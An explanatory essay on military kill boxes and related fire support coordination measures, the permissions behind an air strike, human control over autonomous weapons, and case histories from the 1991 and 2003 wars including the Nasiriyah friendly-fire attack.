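# Kill boxes, engagement zones and human control over weapons through boundaries of area and time

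## Approving a target and approving an area

A kill box is an area of ground, and the airspace above it, where armed forces may attack surface targets for a set period without asking the commander who set it up, known as the establishing commander, to approve each strike. The United States and its coalition partners have used kill boxes mainly for air attacks on enemy forces at some distance from their own troops. Air-defence crews, warships and minelayers also work with zones that determine where they may fire. The practice now matters outside military staffs because some weapons can pick their own targets, and kill boxes have long let a commander approve a place and a time while someone else picks the target.

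A military might target a truck that carries shells to an artillery battery. Analysts at a headquarters have watched the truck for three days and know the shed where the driver parks at night. They write a file on it, choose a bomb, estimate who else the blast might hurt and put the truck on a list. The commander approves the list, and an aircrew takes off with the coordinates of the shed and a time to attack.

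Now suppose nobody at headquarters has heard of the truck. The commander has opened an area to attacks on military vehicles from noon until four. An aircrew on patrol there sees the truck and its shells on the targeting camera, checks the road for other traffic and drops the same kind of bomb.

Both bombs destroy the truck. In the planned strike, a commander approved the attack on that particular truck hours beforehand. In the kill box, the commander approved attacks on a class of vehicle within a set area and period, and the crew chose the truck.

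*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, separates deliberate targeting, which produces planned targets, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets of opportunity. The main difference is timing. Some planned targets are attacked at a fixed time. For others, known as "on call" targets, the staff plans the attack in advance and waits for the target to appear, so the strike usually follows the dynamic procedure. Targets of opportunity include those the staff knew about but left off the current list, and those nobody expected. Older texts use the terms "planned" and "immediate" targeting, which an earlier revision of the manual replaced.

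Dynamic targeting and area approval are separate, although they often go together. A crew that finds an unexpected truck may still have to radio a headquarters and wait for a decision on that truck. A kill box removes only the need to call the commander who established the box.

### Four permissions

"Cleared to fire" can mean at least four things in ordinary speech, and much of the argument about boundaries goes wrong because people confuse these meanings.

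An attack first requires authority to use force, which rests with the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services in an operational area. The commander may delegate this authority to subordinates, and passes on its conditions through rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, against whom and how forces may fight. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for US military lawyers, explains that these rules serve national policy and the needs of the mission as well as the law, and may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion or keep a war from escalating. A commander may therefore forbid attacks on trucks that the law would allow. In a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, Germany argued that attacking an object on the no-strike list does not always break the law, because policy alone may put an object on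 the list.

Clearance of fires is the check that a strike will not hit friendly forces or interfere with other friendly operations. Captain Samuel White, an observer at the US Army's National Training Center, reported in *Clearance of Fires* that most heavy brigades training there had no procedure that ensured it. In the most common method, an officer looked at the situation map and declared a grid square clear if it had no sticker for a friendly unit. This method would miss a patrol that had entered the square if nobody had moved its sticker. Even a perfect check of this kind would not have shown whether a truck in the square was carrying shells or a family's furniture.

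Positive identification means reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. Crews and analysts establish it by sight, electronic emissions, transponders that mark friendly aircraft and vehicles, or other technical means. The commander sets the identification requirements for each type of aircraft and mission. *Joint Fire Support* (2019), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's fire-support manual, also describes a coarser sorting called combat identification, which may only classify something as friend, enemy, neutral or unknown. Staff or crew must then validate the target by checking whether attacking it would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, so an enemy ambulance fails validation even when it is correctly identified as enemy.

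The last permission is to release the weapon. Close to friendly troops, a qualified controller on the ground or in another aircraft normally gives it. In what is called terminal attack control, the controller directs the attacking aircraft and clears it to drop. Someone who points a laser at the truck to guide the bomb cannot clear the drop unless they are also a qualified controller. Farther from friendly troops, the crew may decide for itself or may need an order from a command post.

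The usual holders of the four permissions are these, though commanders can keep or delegate more than the table suggests.

| Permission | Planned strike | Target found during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to use force | Joint force commander or a delegate, through the rules of engagement and the approved target list | The same commander, through the rules of engagement, or a subordinate with delegated authority, who may be the aircrew |
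| Clearance of fires | Staffs, who coordinate the strike in advance and update it | Affected commanders and controllers, during the mission; in a kill box, much of this work comes before the crew arrives |
| Identification | Analysts and targeting staff, with a further check before attack | Aircrew, or the operators of another sensor |
| Release | Crew carrying out the order, or a controller near friendly troops | Crew with authority to engage, a command post, or a controller near friendly troops |

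For a target found during the mission, the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Someone detects a possible target, sensors fix its position and confirm what it is (positive identification), and someone keeps it in view. In the "target" step, people validate the target, resolve restrictions, check that the area is clear, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and decide whether to attack. The order and the attack follow, and then an assessment of the damage. In a large headquarters, different people perform these steps, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff also allow a single aircrew to perform them all and hold the authority to engage. The time available may shrink from days to minutes, but the requirements for identification and validation remain.

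Planned strikes pass through the same steps, mostly to confirm decisions already taken, but sometimes to change or cancel them. Allies have not settled how much the crew must confirm. In its reservation to the 2016 edition of NATO doctrine, Italy maintained that only dynamic targeting always requires positive identification during the execution phase. On that view, a planned strike could apparently rest on an earlier identification. The crew over the shed might then know less about the truck than the crew in the kill box, even though their target was on an approved list.

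### Lines and areas on the map

Staffs speed up or slow down these decisions with fire support coordination measures, which are lines or areas on the map. Permissive measures, such as kill boxes and free-fire areas, let forces fire without coordinating every shot. Restrictive measures, such as no-fire areas, protect troops, civilians or particular sites by forbidding fire or attaching conditions to it. When aircraft attack on the land commander's side of a coordination line and no kill box or similar measure is open, that commander approves each strike in near real time, even if it was scheduled the day before. A permissive measure removes the need for this coordination, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that neither a free-fire area nor a kill box authorizes forces to attack whatever is inside.

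Opening an area also differs from making the area itself the target. The later edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9* includes areas in its definition of a target, alongside structures, objects and people, so a commander could approve a mountain pass as a target to deny it to the enemy. The United States entered a reservation because its own definition covers only an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. Under either definition, a commander who opens a kill box approves attacks on certain targets within it, without determining that the ground, or everyone on it, is a target.

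### The three legal duties

Whoever holds the permissions, the law of war imposes three duties that matter throughout the comparison of zones and weapons.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objects. The truck is a lawful target because it is supplying a battery, but a grocer's truck on the same road is not, even inside a kill box.

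Proportionality forbids an attack when the harm to civilians that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Some attacks on lawful targets are therefore forbidden. If a crowded bus pulls up next to an ammunition truck, the truck is still a military objective, but striking it may now be unlawful.

Precautions are the steps that attackers must take, as far as feasible, to check the target and to spare civilians. A crew might wait until a targeted truck has left a village, use a smaller bomb or approach from another direction. It might also have to call off the attack.

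For a planned strike, the targeting staff prepares a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and their property, for each type of weapon under consideration. Dynamic targeting also requires an estimate, but there is less time to make it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of intelligence work to both. They accept that the file on a target found during the mission may contain less information, but say it must contain enough to meet the operational and legal requirements for attack.

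The planned strike involves more people, more time and a record that others can examine afterwards, but that doesn't necessarily make it better controlled than a strike in the kill box. The estimate describes the shed as it stood when analysts last looked, and the bus may have arrived since. The crew in the kill box has a current view but little time to think about it. The commander remains responsible whether the target was approved on a list or falls within a boundary. As the Joint Chiefs of Staff put it, "nothing relieves the supported commander of the legal obligations associated with targeting."

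### Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition depends on target selection, so a weapon can perform other functions autonomously without meeting it. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate four functions of a weapon: mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. A precision-guided bomb may steer and detonate by itself on a target that a person chose. The Samsung sentry gun they describe uses motion detectors to pick out targets automatically, but it does not move or fire on its own.

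If an autonomous weapon replaces the crew inside the kill box, the commander still authorizes the use of force and the boundary still helps with clearance. The weapon identifies targets by matching its sensor readings to a target profile, a pattern its designers or operators have specified, such as the shape of a military truck. A match triggers the release. Nobody sees the truck beforehand, and the bus goes unnoticed unless the weapon can detect it and has instructions for what to do next.

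Many governments and campaigners say that such weapons must remain under meaningful human control. Roughly, this means that people must understand and influence the use of force enough to answer for what happens. Both how much is enough and the word "control" are disputed. Firlej and Taeihagh trace the American position to the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials preferred "judgment" because "control" might suggest that a person has to keep steering the weapon. Their delegation to the international talks on autonomous weapons said that an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike has control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment.

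That example seriously weakens the idea that a human click on every target is enough, but it gives much less reason to think a click is unnecessary. An operator who approves by reflex might still stop once, on seeing the bus, and that chance is lost if the weapon has no operator. Critics of autonomous weapons can therefore accept the American example and ask for better approval of each target.

Firlej and Taeihagh sort human control into two types. Direct control concerns how far the machine depends on a person, for instance whether an operator can override it. Indirect control concerns how far people can trust the machine to perform as they intend, which the Defense Department seeks to secure through testing, verification and training. A boundary limits where and when the weapon's mistakes can happen, and a commander who knows the ground well may be able to predict what the weapon will meet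 there. But it fits neither type neatly, because it need not give anyone a say over a particular attack and does not make the weapon any better at telling trucks apart. The comparison with the kill box bears on whether a commander who approves only the area, the time and the kind of target has controlled the strike or only limited the damage.

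## What a kill box permits and what it leaves to the attacker

US doctrine limits the kill box to interdiction, which means attacking enemy forces and supplies before they reach the battle. *JP 3-09*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2019 fire-support manual, defines the kill box as a measure for the ground combined with a measure for the airspace above it. Under that definition, an attacker needs neither terminal attack control nor a call to the commander who established the box.

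The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the kill box "a measure, not a mission". They warn that designating one "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area", and they give the same warning about free-fire areas and two of the lines that staffs draw on the map, presumably because some readers had assumed they could attack anything in an open area. Marines who fire beyond one of those lines "must" comply with the rules of engagement and the law of war, while forces firing into a kill box "should". The difference can hardly matter, since a manual on fire support cannot relax either set of duties.

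### The four permissions inside the box

Opening a kill box does not change anyone's authority to use force. The box is a measure rather than a mission, so opening it is not an order to attack and does not add to the targets that the rules of engagement allow. A crew crossing the area with bombs left over from another task gains no right to use them there, and the restrictions that come with the box should keep that crew out.

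A kill box changes the clearance of fires most. The commander who establishes it has agreed in advance that attacks inside it will not hit friendly troops or upset other plans. That holds only because the kill box also keeps out ground units and uninvolved aircraft. The officers White watched at the National Training Center checked the map each time somebody wanted to fire. With a kill box, staffs do most of this checking once, for the whole period, and then depend on everybody staying outside. A patrol that strays in may remain in danger until the period ends unless somebody reports it.

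The definition of a kill box does not waive the requirements for positive identification, target validation or an estimate of civilian harm. A crew cannot determine what a truck is carrying from its presence inside the boundary.

Without the requirement for terminal attack control, a qualified controller no longer has to take part in the attack, but somebody must still hold the authority to release the weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterland Operations* (2020), its doctrine for air attacks on land forces, allows commanders to delegate that authority to the aircrew on an interdiction mission. The crew then attacks without further clearance, following the theatre's rules of engagement and identification standards. In a kill box fairly close to the front, an air support operations center, which works beside an army division, normally coordinates release authority with the main air headquarters.

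Delegation is optional. A commander could open a kill box and still require crews to ask an air headquarters before they drop, so the box would save them only one of two radio calls. Even when the decision is delegated to crews, special forces on the ground, surveillance aircraft or other strike crews may point them to a target or help guide the weapon.

In close air support (air attacks near friendly troops), the ground commander holds release authority and usually passes it to a controller. The U.S. Army's *Fire Support* (2011), an edition since replaced, forbids setting up a kill box specifically for close air support. An aircraft can still start on an interdiction mission and end up flying close air support. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of a special forces team that is finding targets for an interdiction flight when the enemy discovers the team. The aircraft must then protect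 the team, so the mission becomes close air support, whatever the tasking order called it. If this happened in a kill box, the assumption that allowed the crew to work without a controller would no longer hold, even though the box was still open.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the purpose of a kill box is to reduce coordination while preventing friendly fire. That purpose does not mention civilians, whose protection comes from the law, the rules of engagement and any restrictive areas that a staff adds. The commander's agreement to the box is therefore good evidence that somebody has considered where friendly troops are, but much weaker evidence that anybody has considered whether civilians are present.

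### From plan to closure

Suppose the enemy brings shells up a valley road every afternoon. A land commander's staff expects military traffic there from noon until four and has no plan to send troops in before evening. The staff proposes a kill box through its ordinary targeting and planning work. It can define the edges using cells of a reference grid, a river or ridge, a list of coordinates, or a circle around a point. It also has to choose the altitudes and decide whether artillery may fire into the box.

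The staff should then look for places in the valley that need protection. Every force keeps a no-strike list of protected places and a restricted target list of lawful targets that are subject to special conditions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want fire-support staffs to review both lists and draw matching restrictions on the map. The Joint Chiefs warn that civilians may be killed or injured if staffs fail to do so.

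A supported component commander has the power to establish the box. This commander heads the land, air or naval forces that the others are assisting in that operation, acts on authority from the joint force commander, and consults superiors, subordinates, supporting forces and anyone else the box affects. Designated staff may approve the box on the commander's behalf, so a statement that the commander approved the area may mean that a staff officer did.

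Next, the headquarters publishes the box's type, effective time, duration and other details by radio and computer network. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) recommends that a kill box also appear on the airspace control order, which tells forces which blocks of airspace are in use, or on an update to it. The recommendation followed a 2021 test of whether the services' computers could exchange kill box data. Publication there marks the coordination as complete and official and gives every participant the same information. In the opening phase of past large campaigns, headquarters may have updated the order as often as 12 times a day. The procedures also provide options for unexpected targets that leave no time for an update.

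A published kill box is not always in effect. Its label may give fixed times, such as noon to four, or the words "on order", meaning it takes effect only when the commander activates it. A crew therefore has to know the box's current status as well as its location. Fillman and DeFore report that headquarters at every level still have to track that status by hand, for both artillery and aircraft.

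While the box is open, the establishing commander may learn of an attack only when the crew reports it.

The commander who established the box can adjust it when plans change. If troops have to enter the valley at three, the staff must first close the box or move its edge. When any coordination measure changes, the operations staff announces the change and the time it takes effect, then confirms with the liaison officers that the news has gone out. The safe order is to close the box, get the confirmations and only then send the troops. If the staff knows in advance what will trigger a change, such as the capture of a bridge, it can announce a projected time.

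The box closes at its set time or when the commander ends it, and the usual rules for that area then apply again. The US Army's 2011 edition forbids staffs to reuse a box's name. A crew holding yesterday's order might otherwise hear a familiar name and attack the wrong area.

### Blue boxes, purple boxes and places inside them

Staffs use two types of kill box. A blue kill box is for air attacks only. It usually runs from a maximum altitude down to the ground, and artillery shells, rockets and mortar rounds may not normally pass through it or explode inside it. Crews can fly at any height in the box without the risk of being hit by friendly artillery, but the artillery normally cannot attack targets there.

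A purple kill box lets aircraft and artillery fire at the same time by separating them in height. If the box has a floor at 5,000 feet and a ceiling at 20,000, aircraft work between those heights. Howitzers can hit targets in the box with shells that stay below 5,000 feet, and rockets aimed at more distant targets can pass above 20,000. This lets commanders use more weapons against targets in the box, but it also keeps aircrews above the floor, where cloud or distance may make a truck harder to identify.

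A kill box's colour does not indicate how dangerous the area is or how many civilians live there. The box does not have to be drawn in that colour. On a paper map, the US Army marks it with a solid black line and the letters BKB or PKB, along with the headquarters, altitudes and times. In 2011 the Army's computer systems drew kill boxes in different ways, and it told fire-support staff to learn what the symbols on their own display meant.

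Either type can contain smaller areas with stricter rules, and the stricter rule always prevails. The most important for civilians is the no-fire area. If the valley contains a village with a clinic, a unit of any size may draw a no-fire area around the village. Neither weapons nor their effects may enter the area, so a crew may not hit a truck outside the line if fragments would reach the clinic. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow two exceptions. The headquarters that drew the area may approve a particular mission inside it, and troops attacked from inside it may fire back if they need immediate protection, using the least force that will defend them.

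A restrictive fire area is less strict and permits fire that meets stated conditions. A unit that wants to exceed them must first coordinate with the headquarters that set them. For example, a staff could use one to keep large bombs away from a dam while still allowing attacks with smaller weapons.

No-fire areas inside a kill box are the clearest way for a commander to protect civilians through geography alone, but the staff has to know beforehand what to protect. They can list a clinic because its location is fixed, but they can't draw a no-fire area in advance around a bus that will be on the road later, so protecting the bus depends on the attacking crew.

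### Other lines and areas

People outside the military easily confuse kill boxes with several other measures, especially the fire support coordination line. A land or amphibious commander draws this line across the area of operations, often some way ahead of the troops. On the near side, that commander approves each air strike unless a kill box or similar measure is open. On the far side, forces must coordinate with the affected commanders before attacking. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the line does not turn the ground beyond it into a free-fire area. Nor does it mark the edge of the commander's area of operations.

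The position of the fire support coordination line is a compromise between the services. Artillery covers the ground near the troops, and aircraft do most of the killing farther out, so the line should fall roughly where one takes over from the other. If the commander puts it too far forward, there will be a strip that artillery cannot reach and aircraft cannot attack without asking permission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this strip a sanctuary for the enemy. One remedy is a kill box on the near side of the line. Another is the US Marine Corps' battlefield coordination line, beyond which Marine aircraft may attack without approval from the ground commander who holds the area. People have compared this line to a purple kill box because it usually comes with altitude limits for the aircraft.

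A coordinated fire line lets the crews of guns, mortars and other surface weapons fire at surface targets beyond it at any time, within the boundaries of the headquarters that drew it. They don't need to ask the commander who holds that ground, but they still have to coordinate the airspace their shells will pass through.

The free-fire area is most like the kill box. Forces may fire any weapon into it without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up, and aircraft may jettison bombs there that they cannot safely bring home. Jettisoning only makes sense where a falling bomb will hurt nobody. A free-fire area does not automatically separate aircraft from shells, so the US Army advised staffs to consider adding a protected block of airspace when artillery and aircraft jettisoning bombs use the same area.

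By contrast, when two friendly forces move towards each other, the commander over both draws a restrictive fire line between them. Neither force may fire across it without coordinating with the other.

| Measure | Who usually sets it | What it waives | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill box | Supported component commander | Further coordination with the establishing commander, and terminal attack control | Rules of engagement, the law of war, identification, authority to release, and any stricter areas inside |
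| Free-fire area | Commander with authority over the area, usually of a division or larger force | Further coordination with the headquarters that set it up, for any weapon | Rules of engagement and the law of war; the definition includes no waiver of terminal attack control |
| Fire support coordination line | Land or amphibious force commander | That commander's near-real-time approval for strikes beyond the line | Coordination with affected commanders beyond the line; approval of air strikes on the near side |
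| Coordinated fire line | Brigade or division commander, sometimes a battalion commander | Coordination with the commander who holds the ground, for surface weapons firing at surface targets | Airspace coordination, rules of engagement and the law of war |
| Restrictive fire line | Commander over both converging forces | Nothing | Coordination with the other force before any fire across the line |

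Under all five, an attacker must still positively identify targets and meet every duty under the law of war. The five differ in which friendly headquarters the attacker does not have to consult.

### From a grid to a coordination measure

The present definition is fairly recent. According to Fillman and DeFore, planners in South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s divided the map into a grid of squares, which they called kill boxes and used to coordinate attacks by bombers, fighters, helicopters and artillery.

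In the 1991 Gulf War, US-led air forces used a similar grid to attack Iraqi ground forces beyond the fire support coordination line. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) describes each box as "30 degree by 30 degree", which must be a slip for 30 minutes of arc, or half a degree. The paper gives the length of a box as 30 nautical miles, which is about 30 minutes of latitude, whereas 30 degrees would be about 1,800 nautical miles.

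These early boxes mainly kept aircraft apart. Because the theatre had no common system for naming areas, staffs also used them to move aircraft between places. This practice became more established before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the US air command for the region labelled every cell in the operational area a kill box and divided each into nine "keypads". A controller could then send a crew to a kill box to refuel. Kill boxes used for interdiction were called "open", and the land forces agreed not to fire artillery above a set altitude in them.

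Fillman and DeFore write that the name alone did not imply prior coordination in this period, which fits the earlier account, in which the coordination came with the word "open". A pilot who heard only a box number could not tell whether the box was for bombing or for meeting a tanker.

After the invasion, officers from the different services recommended sending aircraft to a kill box only if they were "supposed to kill something". The services adopted this change in their first joint manual on kill boxes, published in June 2005. The manual made the kill box a fire support coordination measure, introduced the blue and purple types, and left navigation to a separate grid. Some participants in the discussions had found the name too barbaric, but the working groups kept it.

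The name "kill box" nearly disappeared after a joint test that began in 2005 produced a rival, the joint fires area. This had no colours and marked only the area of intended effects and the airspace needed to keep aircraft safe. Its full use depended on software that would not arrive before 2009. In May 2008 the group revising the manual adopted some of the joint fires area's procedures but kept the kill box's name and colours. US forces in Korea preferred their own version of the joint fires area. According to Neuenswander and colleagues, its colours showed crews which layer of altitude to keep to, while kill box colours elsewhere showed whether artillery could fire into the same box.

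In 2006 the Secretary of Defense ordered a standard grid for the whole world, the Global Area Reference System. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3900.01C*, an instruction on position reporting, made it the standard way to refer to areas unless a regional commander judged another system critical to the mission. The grid is two-dimensional, so a staff that builds a kill box on it has to add the altitudes.

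A diagram in *Global Area Reference System (GARS)*, an article from the US mapping agency NGA, shows how the names work. The system divides the world into cells measuring 30 minutes of latitude by 30 minutes of longitude. Each cell has four 15-minute quadrants, and each quadrant has nine 5-minute keys. In the example 006AG39, 006AG is the cell, 3 is the quadrant and 9 is the key. The grid starts at the South Pole and the 180th meridian, so that key is in Antarctica.

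A cell's size on the ground depends on its latitude. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres everywhere. A minute of longitude is roughly the same length at the equator but shrinks with the cosine of the latitude, to about 1.57 kilometres at 32 degrees north, in southern Iraq. A 30-minute cell there is therefore about 55 kilometres from north to south and 47 from east to west.

| Unit of the grid | Where staffs use or used it | Approximate sides at 32 degrees north | Approximate area |
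|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute cell | Kill boxes of 1991 and 2003; present grid | 55 by 47 km | 2,600 sq km |
| 15-minute quadrant | Present grid | 28 by 24 km | 650 sq km |
| 10-minute keypad | Kill boxes of 2003 | 18 by 16 km | 290 sq km |
| 5-minute key | Present grid | 9 by 8 km | 73 sq km |

A full cell at that latitude is about the size of Luxembourg. No commander could know what was on every road in it for four hours, so a commander who approves an area that large knows little about what a crew will meet. The smallest key covers about a thirty-sixth of the area, and a staff could plausibly study every village and crossroads in it. But small boxes are harder to fly in. A jet at 800 kilometres an hour crosses a key from south to north in about 40 seconds, so a commander who wants aircraft to search a road may have to join several keys together. Neither the Joint Chiefs of Staff nor the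 US Army sets a maximum size or duration in its definition of the kill box.

The 2009 revision of the kill box manual adopted the worldwide grid and added a kill box coordinator. Further editions followed in 2014, 2018 and October 2022. The Air Land Sea Application Center, which writes procedures that the US services share, describes the current edition, *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), as a single source for planning and using kill boxes. The center restricts its distribution. Fillman and DeFore note that the exact way to enter a box on the airspace control order is also controlled information.

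The joint definition may have changed as well. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's chart of manuals, *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy* (25 March 2025), still lists *Joint Fire Support* but gives no edition date for it. Only holders of a military access card can open the current text.

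## How kill boxes worked in 1991 and 2003, and how boundaries fail

In the 1991 Gulf War, planners under Brigadier General Buster Glosson of the US Air Force laid a grid of kill boxes over Kuwait and southern Iraq. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that most of the Iraqi army was in nine blocks of this grid, each 30 miles on a side. If those are nautical miles, the nine blocks covered about 28,000 square kilometres, an area slightly smaller than Belgium. The magazine uses "kill box" for a quarter of a block, 15 miles on a side, while Neuenswander and colleagues use it for the whole block.

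### The killer scouts of 1991

The grid made it easier to send many aircraft to the same region, but pilots often could not tell which tanks they were supposed to attack. Lieutenant Colonel Mark Welsh, who flew F-16 fighters there, lists the difficulties in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Day of the Killer Scouts* (1993). Cloud hid the target until the pilot had begun to dive. The unit named in the orders looked the same as the armoured units around it. With so many aircraft arriving, nobody could stay long enough to check, and smoke hid the damage afterwards. On 3 February one group of pilots landed believing they had bombed empty revetments, the earth shelters where Iraqi crews parked their vehicles. Pilots could have seen more from lower down, but Glosson kept the minimum altitude because he expected to lose more aircraft below it.

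His staff borrowed an idea from Vietnam, where crews had flown fast jets over heavily defended areas to find targets and direct other aircraft. From 4 February, pairs of F-16s patrolled the boxes as "killer scouts". A pair spent an hour over its boxes, refuelled and returned, usually three times in a mission of five and a half hours. The scouts checked whether the targets in the day's orders were still there and searched for others. When a flight of fighters arrived, the scouts cleared it to attack its assigned target or sent it to a better one, and the flight's leader then ran the attack. On the first day, the scouts found that some of the Iraqi units in the orders had moved, leaving only revetments.

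During one two-hour period that day, 120 fighters attacked under the scouts' direction, an average of one a minute. Several pairs of scouts shared the work, but they still had little time to study each target. Scouts might cover six boxes at once, an area of about 18,500 square kilometres, slightly larger than Kuwait. The job eventually took 32 sorties a day and nearly all of one squadron's flying.

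Scouts usually flew between 15,000 and 30,000 feet. Iraqi troops put out decoys, and shadows made it hard to see what a revetment held, so the most useful equipment on board was binoculars. When low cloud blocked the view, the scouts looked for groups of moving vehicles on radar, which could not show what the vehicles were carrying. They passed the coordinates to other aircraft, which also bombed by radar.

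Glosson claimed that the scouts made the F-16 force three or four times as effective. This is a commander's estimate of his own programme, reported by one of its pilots, but the empty revetments make a large improvement believable. The kill boxes defined where aircraft could attack without getting in each other's way, but the Air Force still had to commit most of a squadron to finding out what was in them.

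### Open boxes and the coordination line in 2003

The boxes stayed the same size in Kosovo and at the start of the war in Afghanistan. In 2002 the US air command for the Middle East wrote procedures for the coming invasion of Iraq, called Kill Box Interdiction-Close Air Support, which set out the system of keypads and "open" boxes. Crews flew armed reconnaissance and surveillance in the boxes, or waited there on call until someone found a target. Fillman and DeFore point out that the boxes did not appear on the airspace control order. A crew therefore could not check the order to see whether a box was open.

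Crews still had to identify each target. In Defense One's *When the Enemy Is Everywhere* (2016), DeFore said that a crew might be certain a vehicle was not friendly and still hold fire, because it could be a farm vehicle or a truck carrying food aid. The article argues that kill boxes worked well in the invasion because crews could recognise Iraqi military vehicles by sight, and that this became impossible once the war turned into a guerrilla conflict. But Marine Corps University's history of the battle for Nasiriyah, a city in southern Iraq, describes fighters in civilian clothes firing rifles and rockets from doorways as early as 23 March 2003, the fourth day of the war.

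The services argued mainly about the fire support coordination line. Short of that line, aircraft need the land commander's approval for each strike unless a kill box is open. Air officers objected that the Army had set the line too deep. The Marines avoided the problem by opening kill boxes short of the line, though they had to know that none of their own troops were inside.

*Beyond Close Air Support*, a study by RAND, a US research organisation that does much of its work for the military, recommends replacing the coordination line with a more flexible grid of kill boxes when technology permits. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2006) reported on another RAND study, in which David Johnson drew on five wars to argue for an overhaul of joint doctrine. Johnson wanted the Air Force to lead major combat operations, with the Army concentrating on victory on the ground and on stabilising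 the country afterwards. His proposal shows that the dispute over the line was also about the services' roles, because whoever controls the ground between the troops and the line has a large say in which service fights the enemy there.

With a grid, a commander can open one area while keeping its neighbour closed, whereas moving a line changes the rules for everything between its old and new positions. But a grid has more boundaries, and each can fail. Staffs may draw a boundary in the wrong place, conditions may change after they draw it, or the people who must obey it may never hear of it. An attacker may also obey the boundary and still misjudge what is inside.

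### Boundaries in the wrong place

A coordination line that is too deep shelters the enemy, while one that is too shallow can expose friendly troops or let aircraft attack where the land commander has other plans. Both mistakes arise because the line's placement depends on a forecast of where the armies will be.

At Nasiriyah, commanders based a boundary on a poor forecast. Intelligence reports indicated that the U.S. Army had defeated the Iraqi division near the city and that the remaining troops would quickly surrender or withdraw. Commanders did not want to endanger civilians for a fight that might not happen, so before the battle they made the city a restrictive fire area, where forces may fire only under set conditions. The Marines therefore entered without planned air support and found several Iraqi units ready to fight. Marine Corps University notes that aircraft could have attacked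 many targets north of the city earlier. Instead, the Marines' air controllers had to improvise all day.

The commanders had sound reasons for protecting the city. Civilians were still living in houses near the fighting, as Marine officers later told the family of one of the dead. Heavier bombing beforehand might have saved Marines, but it might also have killed some of those civilians. However, the restriction came with a plan that assumed little resistance.

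### Boundaries that go out of date

The battle at Nasiriyah also led to one of the best-documented friendly-fire attacks of the war. A Marine air controller, working under the rules for close air support, cleared two aircraft to attack anything in an area. The area was not a kill box, and nobody had arranged to keep friendly troops out of it.

A Marine battalion was to seize two bridges, one over the Euphrates and another over the Saddam Canal on the northern edge of the city. Company B would lead, swinging round to the east, and Company C would follow. After crossing the Euphrates, Company B's vehicles sank through ground that looked firm into silt and sewage. Power lines, buildings and crowded frequencies cut most of the battalion's radio links. Company C's commander crossed the river, saw no sign of Company B and assumed that it had driven straight on. He took his own company through the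 city to the canal bridge. At about one o'clock he managed to tell the battalion commander that he held it, but almost nobody else heard the message, and the link then failed again.

Company B's air controller therefore believed that his company was the foremost American unit. With heavy fire coming from beyond the canal, he called for help on the emergency frequency, and two A-10s, Air Force jets designed to destroy tanks, answered. He could see neither the jets nor their targets. He and the pilots used the smoke from a burning vehicle north of the bridge as a reference point, without knowing that the vehicle belonged to Company C. After checking with his company commander that no Marines were farther forward, he cleared the jets to attack anything north of the canal.

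The canal had been a safe limit that morning, but Company C had crossed it before the controller cleared the jets to attack. The jets bombed and strafed the company. When Marines put their wounded into armoured vehicles and drove back over the bridge, the pilots reported a column heading south. Intelligence had warned of Iraqi armour moving that way, so the controller cleared an attack on the column too. The jets destroyed two of the vehicles outside the area he had originally opened, hitting them with missiles 100 and 200 metres south of the bridge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details ‘Friendly Fire’ Casualties in Deadly Battle*.

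At one point he thought he saw American Humvees ahead and told the pilots to stop. He again asked Company B's commander whether anyone was in front of them, got the same answer and cleared the jets to resume. The second check was no more reliable than the first because the commander knew no more than he did. Marines under attack fired red flares, the signal to cease fire, but the pilots failed to recognise them. The attacks had gone on for about 15 minutes when a lieutenant in Company C found a radio with a long aerial and reached the battalion.

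Eighteen Marines died that day. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) states that US Central Command, the headquarters for the war, found that enemy fire had killed eight of them but could not determine what had killed the other ten. Salon (2004) reported that laboratory tests had shown the jets killed nobody. The official summary does not support this, since investigators could not rule out that the jets had killed some of the ten. At least eight Marines testified that they had seen the jets kill or wound comrades, and the investigating board had attributed more of the casualties to friendly fire before revising its findings. The jets' gun-camera tapes might have settled some of this, but Associated Press' *Communication breakdown blamed for friendly fire incident* (2004) reports that nobody preserved them for the investigators. When crews choose targets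 within an area, such recordings may be the best evidence of what they thought they were attacking.

The investigators blamed the controller. A standing order required him to get the battalion commander's approval before clearing attacks when he could see neither the aircraft nor the target. He told the investigators he had thought that reaching the commander would take a very long time, if he could reach him at all, and that Marines would die if he waited. They found that the pilots had acted appropriately. Another Marine controller disagreed, telling Salon that the pilots had made eight passes in clear daylight without ever confirming what they were shooting at. A Central Command spokesman replied that reports of ground fire had kept the jets high until the controller cleared them to attack. According to Salon, Air Force regulations did not require the pilots to confirm targets by sight.

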